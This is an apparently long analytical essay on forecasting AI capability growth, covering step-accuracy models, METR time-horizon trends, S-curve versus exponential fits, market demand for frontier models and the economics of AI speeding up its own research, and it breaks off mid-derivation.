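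Each row after the second adds a tenth as many points of accuracy as the row above it, but about ten times as many steps. When p is close to 1, ln p is nearly −(1 − p), so the length at even odds is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length, even if accuracy rises only from 99.98% to 99.99%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks make progress look slower than it is. If the task length a model completes half the time doubles five times, from 1 step to 32, its accuracy per step rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. Accuracy seems to level off while the length grows exponentially. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The formula is compatible with both LeCun's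 pessimism and the paper's argument, because a model with a fixed error rate will almost certainly fail a long enough task, but lowering that rate increases the length it can manage.

The formula alone does not turn diminishing returns to compute into increasing ones. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute cut step errors by about a third, as it cuts reducible loss when parameters and data grow together. Models could then complete tasks about 1.5 times as long with each tenfold increase. Task length would grow without limit, but each added unit of compute would add fewer steps than the one before. Returns per unit would increase only if the error rate fell more than tenfold for each tenfold increase in compute. If step accuracy had a ceiling of 99.5%, task length would stop growing at 138 steps.

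### The running-total experiments

Sinha and colleagues wanted a task so easy that any failure would come from its length. They gave each model a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%. Larger models lasted considerably more turns than smaller ones, but the researchers chose not to fit a scaling law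 because they had at most four sizes in each family.

The models fell short of the formula because their accuracy dropped as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With a fully correct record, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect, while smaller ones had become less accurate, so length alone hurts small models. But all the models, including the largest, did worse the more errors the record contained. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. Their explanation is that language models learn to continue the pattern of a text, so after many errors they are likely to make another.

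Reasoning before answering removed the effect. Qwen3 models in their "thinking" mode kept their accuracy on turn 100 even when every earlier total was wrong. Deleting old turns also helped, but this works only for tasks that don't depend on early details. Telling models to recheck their totals helped little, partly because the models made new mistakes while checking.

The effect may also matter in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks of this kind and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They admit that it is often a matter of opinion which step was wrong.

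A further test measured the largest number of words that each model could be given at once and still add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six. The last column below applies the formula to the results for reasoning models, assuming that the error rate is constant and errors are independent.

| Model | Steps completed | Implied step accuracy |
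|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in step accuracy corresponds to an 18-fold difference in length. All four models are more than a year old, so the exact numbers matter less now than the contrast.

One objection is that a few lines of ordinary code would add up the numbers perfectly. Sinha and colleagues reply that models cannot hand every step of their reasoning to a program, and that they must also choose and use their tools reliably. They regard improvement on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

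### Error correction and Ord's constant-hazard model

In the formula, any mistake fails the whole task, but a programmer who breaks something can often find and fix it. If a system makes a mistake on 1% of steps and fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave a mistake unfixed. The length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693, the same gain as if it had made a tenth as many mistakes.

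Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tried a version of the formula on METR's measurements, with human working time in place of steps. In this model an agent has the same chance of failing in each successive minute's worth of work, a *constant hazard rate*. Its chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive element. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, because doubling the length squares the chance of success.

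The model also predicts how much shorter the horizon becomes when a user wants more reliability. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 0.25. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that, across AI models, the 80% horizon is roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon. Ord considered the Claude result close enough, given the noise, but both ratios suggest that agents fail at short tasks more often than the model predicts.

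Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve called the Weibull distribution:

chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The hazard rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and a value of about 0.37 for people. As models improved over the years, h lengthened but k hardly changed.

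| Task length, relative to 50% horizon | Constant hazard, k = 1 | AI agents, k = 0.6 | People, k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than the constant-hazard model predicts, but the tasks they can complete reliably are much shorter than it predicts. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the constant-hazard model gives a 99% horizon of about nine minutes, while the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives about half a minute. METR's own logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and, by Ord's account, gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull's. Ord concludes that nobody knows how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability, although much useful work requires that reliability.

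The hazard rate may fall because agents recover from mistakes, or because they are past the hardest part once they have understood the task. Ord pointed out in 2025 that the fall could also come from averaging over tasks with different risks per minute. Averaging over easy and hard problems produces the power law in repeated sampling in the same way.

METR's repeated runs point towards averaging, since GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs or failed in all six on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon. If random slips gave every task a 50% chance of success, all six runs would end the same way on only one task in 32. Many failures therefore seem to come from tasks the system cannot do, and fewer slips per step would not help much with those. METR's paper likewise attributes the growth in horizons to better reasoning, better use of tools and greater reliability. The step-accuracy formula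 explains how small gains can let a system complete longer tasks within its abilities, but it is a poor guide to how quickly those abilities expand.

### The cost of trying again

If a buyer can tell success from failure, an unreliable agent can simply try again. Suppose an agent costs c for each hour of human work it attempts, and a person costs w. With a constant hazard rate, a task of t hours takes 2^(t/h) attempts on average, so the agent's expected cost is

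c·t·2^(t/h),

while the person's is w·t. The agent is cheaper only if t is less than h·log₂(w/c). A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *agent economics a botec on feasibility*, infers that price cuts alone cannot do much to widen the range of tasks worth giving to agents. With a horizon of one hour and an agent a hundred times cheaper than a person, the limit is 6.6 hours. Making the agent another ten times cheaper raises the limit to 10 hours, but doubling its horizon raises it to 13.3.

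The argument assumes that nobody can check the work until the end. If the buyer can check it every hour, each one-hour piece takes two attempts on average. A six-hour task requires 12 hours' worth of attempts instead of 384, and cost grows in proportion to the task's length. A follow-up post, *on economics of a s i agents*, objects that when hazard rates decline, starting a fresh agent on each piece brings back the high early risk. But with k = 0.6 and free checks, a task of four horizons takes about 20 horizons' worth of work if done in one piece, but only 8 if split into four. This objection matters less than how many tasks have intermediate results that someone can check cheaply.

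### Altman's claim about value

In February 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the socioeconomic value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

Any claim that returns to spending increase depends on the word "super-exponential". Suppose each doubling of resources adds one unit of intelligence. If each unit multiplies value by 1.5, doubling spending raises value by only 50%, so returns to spending diminish even though value grows exponentially with intelligence. If each unit doubles value, value grows in proportion to spending. Returns increase only if the multiplier is above 2. Super-exponential value means that the multiplier keeps rising, so it could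 pass 2 even if it started lower.

Longer tasks might make value grow faster than test scores, since employers often pay people for their time. But if each unit of intelligence halves the error rate and buyers pay in proportion to task length, value doubles with each unit, which is only exponential growth. Lewis's objection to capability scales also applies, because Altman gives no unit for intelligence, and stretching or compressing the scale would change the shape of the value curve.

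### What buyers pay for better models

Recent market data give little support for a rising multiplier. The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* reported in October 2026 that demand for the best models was weakening. EconoTimes' *Estimate Finds a Weaker Link Between Model Intelligence and Developer Traffic* (2026) reported that ten more points of measured intelligence were associated with 20% more developer traffic, down from nearly 69% in late 2025.

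If those percentages compound, a 30-point lead was associated with nearly five times the traffic in late 2025 and 1.7 times in October. Both relationships are exponential, but the newer one is much flatter. Demand would have been super-exponential only if the percentage had risen as models improved. As EconoTimes notes, the estimate is a correlation, and it measures traffic rather than users.

*Does a model's benchmark score predict how much it's actually used?* (2026), an automated analysis from The Stochastic Parrot, found no clear relationship between the two among 26 popular models in November. Its margin of error includes a 20% gain in use per ten benchmark points but excludes a 69% gain. The analysis covered only models among the 50 most used, and leaving out weak models that hardly anyone uses probably makes the estimated gain too small.

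The best models look better in spending data than in traffic data. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) covers a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models. Models with openly published parameters, which are usually cheaper, handled 78% of its tokens in late November, up from 31% a year earlier. Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the money, so buyers paid roughly ten times as much per token for them. Paid tokens grew 52-fold and spending 8.4-fold from January to late November, although spending has not kept pace with use since early October.

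A developer can prosper even when its most expensive model sells poorly. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, cites billing data from companies that use Ramp's credit cards. In July, Fable 5 accounted for 8% of these companies' spending on Anthropic's models, and the cheaper Opus 4.8 accounted for 28%. Anthropic's annualised revenue still rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July.

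Developers adopt new models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from the software company Vercel showing that most AI traffic runs on models less than two months old. But a new model is not necessarily the most capable or the most expensive.

None of these figures measures the total value of AI. When a cheap model becomes good enough for a job, buyers are better off, though they have less reason to pay extra for the best model. Developers need buyers to pay a premium for the latest improvement in order to fund the next model. The data are evidence that this premium is not growing rapidly, but they do not show that the benefits to users have stopped growing.

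### Tasks that need near-perfection and tasks that need one success

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that demand for capability depends heavily on the job. In data from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure, programmers chose models close to the best available, while people used much weaker ones for role-play and translation. For many uses, the extra capability of the leading models did not appear to justify the price. They also estimated that in the short run a 1% price cut for a model raises its use by only slightly more than 1%, so lower prices alone would leave spending almost unchanged. The much faster growth on OpenRouter in 2026 suggests that better models and new uses, especially agents, also mattered.

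An average over all these buyers hides opposite patterns, such as those for a company that wants software to pay 10,000 invoices a day without supervision and for a mathematician who wants a proof that a computer can check.

| Success rate per attempt | Wrong payments per day | Average attempts per proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900 | 100 |
| 2% | 9,800 | 50 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2 |
| 99% | 100 | 1.01 |
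| 99.9% | 10 | 1.001 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 1.0001 |

For the mathematician, raising the success rate from 1% to 2% halves the cost of a proof, and raising it from zero to 1% makes a proof possible. The invoice software is useless at 1% or 2%. If the company can tolerate only one wrong payment a day, its staff must check every invoice until the success rate reaches 99.99%, so the company gets most of the savings only at that point. Going from 99% to 99.9% saves the mathematician less than 1% of the cost of a proof but removes nine-tenths of the company's errors.

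## Telling exponential growth over time from the start of an S-curve

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. This is almost certainly the start of an S-curve, as sceptics often point out, because no exponential lasts for ever. But that doesn't help us predict when the growth will slow. The time horizon could level off at tasks of ten hours or tasks of ten years, and anyone planning around it would need very different plans for each.

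### What early data reveal about a ceiling

Suppose the horizon y follows a logistic curve with ceiling L, and let E be the exponential that the curve matches at its very beginning. Rearranging the logistic formula gives

1/y = 1/E + 1/L.

When y has reached a fraction f of the ceiling, it is therefore below the exponential by the same fraction, so at 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below the exponential.

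A 10% gap is far too small to see in METR's data. *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update, estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729. The lower end is 47% below the estimate. A logistic curve doesn't fall that far below its exponential until it reaches 47% of its ceiling, which is almost its inflection point. Going from 10% to 47% takes three more doublings of the exponential, or about 13 months at the pace METR had measured since 2023. METR (2026) notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the models' results are correlated.

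Small measurement errors also have a large effect on the estimated ceiling. Suppose someone knows the exponential exactly, and it has reached 4.4 hours. A measured horizon of 4 hours then implies a ceiling of 44 hours. A measurement 10% lower implies a ceiling of 20 hours, and one 10% higher implies no ceiling. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting S-curves to its trend, which is that small differences can produce very different ceilings when the data come only from the left side of the curve.

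The next table compares an exponential with two S-curves that begin in the same way.

| Exponential | S-curve with a 400-hour ceiling | S-curve with a 40-hour ceiling | Doubling time of the 40-hour curve, relative to its start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.0 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| 4 hours | 4.0 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 16 hours | 15.4 | 11.4 | 1.4 |
| 64 hours | 55 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 256 hours | 156 | 35 | 7.4 |

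The last column is often the better warning, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change it. A logistic curve's doubling time lengthens by a factor of 1 + E/L as the curve climbs, and at the inflection point it is twice its starting value.

All this assumes that the ceiling applies to the horizon in hours. It could instead apply to an underlying ability that rises with the logarithm of the horizon. In that case, a straight line on a logarithmic chart might be the near-linear middle of an S-curve, and a trend that has looked steady for years could already be about halfway to its ceiling.

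A statistical reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, tested a ceiling of this kind. It fitted four curves for ability over time to METR's results: a straight line (which means exponential growth in the horizon), two curves that accelerated, and one that saturated. All four fitted about equally well. The straight line reaches a one-month horizon around September 2028, and the accelerating curves reach it eight to ten months earlier, while the saturating curve almost never reaches it. The reanalysis also fitted a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, but the data did not narrow down that date.

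A commenter from METR objected that most of these shapes would fit badly if the data went back to GPT-2 in 2019. When the author added the older models, the four shapes still fit about equally well, although any single smooth curve fit poorly near a visible kink around 2024.

### Doubling times of the time horizon

If the time horizon were nearing a ceiling, its doubling time should be getting longer. The published estimates have mostly become shorter.

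| Published | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months |
| August 2025 | 2025 only | About 135 days |
| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026 | Recent leading models, with harder tasks | About 3.6 months (110 days) |

The August figure is from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), which put the doubling time for 2024 at about 185 days. The latest figure follows an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that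 would take a person about one working week.

These numbers are not strictly comparable, because they cover different periods and METR changed the tasks along the way. In January 2026 it expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, even though the models were mostly the same. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks likely have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so show a slightly different trend.

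Uncertainty about how long the tasks take people matters much less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis, allowing for failed human attempts and guessed completion times. This changed the doubling time by at most 10%, although counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. That would make the completion times for those tasks too short compared with those for easier ones, and could change the doubling time.

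Measurements of the newest models became less precise during 2026 because METR was running out of tasks that these models could fail. When a model passes nearly everything, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of very long tasks, and adding or dropping a few of them can change the estimate a lot. The original set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. METR raised the number of these tasks to 31, which brought the upper end down to 2.3 times the estimate, but it had timed people on only five of the 31 and used estimated times for the rest.

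*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval is wide enough to fit either a sharp slowdown or a sharp acceleration. By May, when METR added its warning about horizons above 16 hours, the test had saturated although the models were still improving. A reader who saw only the flattening scores could easily have mistaken the test's saturation for a plateau in the models' abilities.

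The data since 2023 make a ceiling only two or three times the current horizon look unlikely. The confidence interval for the 131-day doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days. A logistic curve that began with a doubling time of 131 days would slow to 161 days when it reached 19% of its ceiling, and much more slowing than that should have been visible. If the ceiling is more than about five times the current horizon, the slowing so far could be too small to detect.

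### Whether progress sped up in 2024

The shorter doubling times suggest that progress accelerated around 2024, when developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the scores of models released in the following six months.

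On three of the four measures (the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The comparison is weak evidence on whether a plateau is coming, because only the two curves made of separate straight lines could have bent downward, and the other six were built to rise steadily or accelerate.

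Lewis suspects that the tests produced the acceleration. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, METR's original set combined 66 single actions that take people up to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks from the HCAST collection that take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven research tasks that take at least eight hours. Percentage scores began to rise faster once models had passed about a quarter of the tasks, roughly where the single actions end and HCAST begins.

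An HCAST task can be thought of as a chain of single actions, so a small gain in accuracy on each action produces a much larger gain on the whole task. Steady progress would therefore appear to speed up once the longer tasks began to determine the score.

Lewis makes a parallel argument about the Epoch Capabilities Index. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do, and many of them test the mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning at which the new models excel. If Lewis is right, the index and the time horizon agree because they share a flaw, so neither corroborates the other. WeirdML, a single test, fits this account. Epoch AI offers a different explanation, that WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not targeted that setting. It also notes that WeirdML has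 only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another distortion in the same period. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need to complete it. The paper instead estimates this relationship from the data, and finds that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a model improved at a constant pace, its horizon would grow faster across the flat range than outside it.

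The leading models crossed the flat stretch during 2024. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the newer tasks in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes in February 2025, a doubling every 80 days. Growth then continued at nearly the same pace, though it should have slowed if the flat stretch were the whole explanation. GPT-5 reached 214 minutes in August 2025, a doubling about every 90 days. Comparisons between two models are very noisy, but the 110-day figure from November 2026 also suggests that the faster pace outlasted the flat stretch.

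This check does not rule out Lewis's explanation, because HCAST tasks would keep inflating measured progress for as long as they made up most of the test. Settling the question would take a test that has stayed the same since before 2024 and is still hard enough for current models. Epoch AI says the shortage of such tests limits its own analysis. Some acceleration in programming and mathematics seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

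### The forecast of a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to horizon against release date for the 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that had been the best of their time. METR had reported that such a fit put the inflection point far in the future, but theirs put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

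They compared five curves by their average squared error. The errors are evidently in square minutes, since no horizon in the data was longer than three hours. Taking the square root gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One S-curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Two S-curves combined | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
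| Two flexible curves combined | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Two exponentials combined | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The scoring favours the single S-curve, which seems to win easily. It uses squared errors in minutes, which depend almost entirely on the longest horizons. Suppose one curve is exactly right for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, but ten times too high for an early GPT-4, at 54 minutes instead of 5.4. Its squared error is about 2,400. A second curve that is exactly right for GPT-4 but 30% too low for Codex-Max has a squared error of about 2,700, so it scores worse. If errors are measured in doublings, as on a logarithmic scale, the tenfold mistake has about 40 times the squared error of the 30% one.

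A logarithmic scale suits the uncertainty in METR's estimates better than a scale in raw minutes. On the original tasks, the interval was 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for that version of GPT-4 and 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5. Each interval extends roughly a factor of two above and below the estimate, but the first is 8 minutes wide and the second is 213. A fit in raw minutes therefore gives the most weight to the largest estimates, which are the least precise in minutes.

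METR had also fitted its exponential to the logarithms, so scoring it in minutes measured an error that the fit had not been designed to minimise. Ge and colleagues had fitted the single S-curve to minimise that error, and the S-curve has an extra adjustable constant. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for reasons like these and say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

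Their second model explains why growth might look exponential and then stop. It splits a system's ability into two parts:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning).

The base part comes from pretraining and other ordinary training, and the reasoning part is zero for models that do not reason before answering. Each part follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are fitted constants. When two growing quantities multiply, their percentage growth rates add. If each doubles every eight months, the product doubles every four. Once one levels off, the product's doubling time returns to eight months, and once both have levelled off, the product stops growing. In the fit, the base part's inflection point falls in November 2024 and the reasoning part's on 6 June 2026.

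Ge and colleagues proved that a product of many staggered S-curves grows exponentially at first and eventually flattens. In the simplified version used for the proof, the percentage growth rate can only fall, because every component is present from the start and each one slows in turn. In the fitted version, that rate can rise for a while, because the reasoning factor is 1 plus a term that starts small. They accept that a further breakthrough would add another S-curve to either version and could keep the product growing.

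Later models have exceeded both forecasts. On the tasks that Ge and colleagues used, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes in August. Their single S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which falls between those dates, so it must level off at between about 3 and 4.5 hours. Opus 4.5 was slightly above that range at 289 minutes. METR had measured it before the paper appeared, but the paper's data did not include it.

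Two weeks after the paper, METR added Opus 4.6, and even the lower end of the interval for its horizon, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. That result alone was not conclusive, because METR had measured Opus 4.6 on the newer tasks. Those tasks had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the ceiling by as much would put the ceiling inside Opus 4.6's interval. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week is conclusive, because it is far above even the raised ceiling.

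The two-part model allowed more growth. Its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026, and the reasoning part could at most double after its inflection point. At METR's seven-month doubling time, Codex-Max's 173 minutes would have grown to nearly six hours by June 2026, so the two-part model's ceiling was probably around 12 hours. GPT-6 Astra is well above that too.

Exponential forecasts did better, but they depended on the assumed doubling time. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes on the newer tasks, doubling every 131 days gives about 40 hours (one working week) by early November 2026, while doubling every 196 days gives only about 18 hours. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed 24 hours for the end of the year, with about a 20% chance of more than 40.

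### Alexander's reply and the Lindy rule

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the forecast by Ge and colleagues as its leading example of a common mistake. Every exponential may eventually become an S-curve, but not necessarily at the moment someone analyses it.

Alexander also cites solar power. Year after year, the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook projected that the pace of new installations would level off, but it kept rising. Another example is the United Nations' forecasts for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed the decline easing just after the latest data. The decline continued, although Alexander acknowledges that it may recently have stopped in South Korea.

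Alexander picked these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they don't show how often forecasts of a plateau succeed. The same essay also describes a trend that did level off. The airspeed record rose as several generations of engine each improved and then reached their limits, and it has stayed at about 3,500 km/h since. Still, solar power and birth rates show that feeling a trend has gone on long enough is poor evidence that it is about to end.

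Alexander says that the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand the process behind it. For someone who understands nothing about it, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. The rule follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend is a years old, the chance that it lasts at least s more years is then

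a/(a + s).

Alexander dates the current era of AI to 2019, which made it seven years old. The rule gives it a 7/9 chance of lasting at least two more years, and so a 22% chance of ending sooner. The median is seven more years, but the average is infinite because a few trends last enormously longer than the rest.

The answer depends heavily on when the clock starts, as the same calculation shows for December 2026.

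| Start of the trend | Age | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 7.8 years | 20% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.7 years | 35% |
| o1-preview, the first reasoning model, September 2024 | 2.2 years | 47% |

The Lindy forecast depends on how the dispute over Lewis's argument is resolved. If the 2024 acceleration was real, the fast trend is young, and the Lindy rule gives it roughly even odds of lasting two more years. If the acceleration was an artifact of the tests, there has been one steady trend since 2019, and the rule gives it better odds of lasting that long.

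The time horizon trend can be used to test the rule. When METR published the seven-month doubling time in March 2025, the trend was about six years old, so the rule gave it an 86% chance of lasting at least another year. By METR's later estimates, growth had already become faster than that. The rule estimates how long a trend will last but not whether growth will then speed up or slow down, which matters if AI begins to speed up its own development.

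The assumption that we are observing AI progress at a random moment is also doubtful. People ask how long progress can continue partly because spending on AI has become so large, and large spending is a reason to expect a limit. According to Alexander, forecasters who model scaling in detail think developers can keep it up at the current rate for another few years. Their estimate is more informative than the rule's seven years, because the rule ignores data centres and budgets. Since their estimate concerns the growth of an input, it also suggests when progress over time might slow even if the returns to compute stay the same.

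### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

The time horizon could keep growing exponentially on METR's tasks while growing more slowly, or from a much lower level, in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's time horizon with data OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. For the same models, Naam's estimate of the 80% horizon on METR's scale is 33 times as long as the 80% horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

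Naam's figures for the best model available on 1 September 2026 are further apart. The estimate on METR's scale is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

By METR's own account, a large gap is unsurprising. METR had found that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through programs on a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, and that success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. The choice of whose working time to measure could also explain part of the gap. If the companies measured tasks by the time their own engineers need, the same work would count as much shorter, as it did when METR's staff worked on METR's own code.

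Naam had to estimate the METR time horizons in the comparison by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The conversion is exponential, so a small error in the index becomes a large error in hours. Critics have objected to the use of the index, and Naam's addendum also responds to suggestions that Anthropic is simply far ahead of the two companies and that some of the internal tasks are impossible.

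Impossible tasks would matter a lot at 80% reliability. If 15% of the requests were impossible, a model would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, no model could reach 80% at any task length.

The 80% horizon is hard to estimate even on METR's own tasks. METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 15 minutes. The reanalysis that fitted four growth curves got 21 minutes for a task of typical difficulty and less than one minute for a task picked at random, because tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty. A statistician who works with METR also used the random-task definition, but got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. Part of Naam's gap could therefore come from the statistical method.

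Even a real 33-fold gap would not by itself change the shape of the curve. The gap is five doublings, so if models improved at internal work as fast as at METR's tasks, their horizon on internal work would lag by about 18 months. Naam's more important claim is that models improve more slowly at internal work. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far less than an extension of METR's trend would predict. If that continued, the gap would keep widening, and METR's chart would be a poor guide to when AI could do a company's research. But this is only four months of data from one company, and staff may have given the models harder work as the models improved, which would hold down the measured horizon.

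METR's November update suggests that the trend may not apply to tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Reinforcement learning has produced rapid gains where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. With a success rate of zero, the design task has no doubling time and so no trend to extend yet.

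## Allowing for AI that speeds up its own development

Extending a trend in AI performance assumes that whatever drives it will continue as before. One driver is research, and AI systems now do part of that research. If better systems speed up the development of even better ones, progress could accelerate even as each improvement becomes harder to find than the last.

### Falling research productivity

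In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much improvement a given number of researchers produces, and found it falling in almost every field they studied. The density of transistors on computer chips doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took about 18 times as many researchers as at the start. The pattern extends from agriculture to semiconductors, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), and it means that steady growth needs ever more research effort.

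An 18-fold increase is only about four doublings, though, and chip density doubled about 20 times over the same period. Each doubling of research effort therefore came with about five doublings of density. Suppose chips could do the research themselves, so that doubling their density also doubled the number of researchers. Keeping up the pace would take only about a fifth of a doubling in researchers for each doubling of density, so progress would speed up even though each researcher's productivity kept falling.

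### The feedback calculation

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this reasoning to AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They define r as the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software is twice as efficient when the same chips can do twice as much work with it.

Let A be efficiency and E cumulative effort, both starting at 1, so that

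A = E^r.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so new effort arrives at a rate proportional to A. With a suitable unit of time,

dE/dt = A = E^r,

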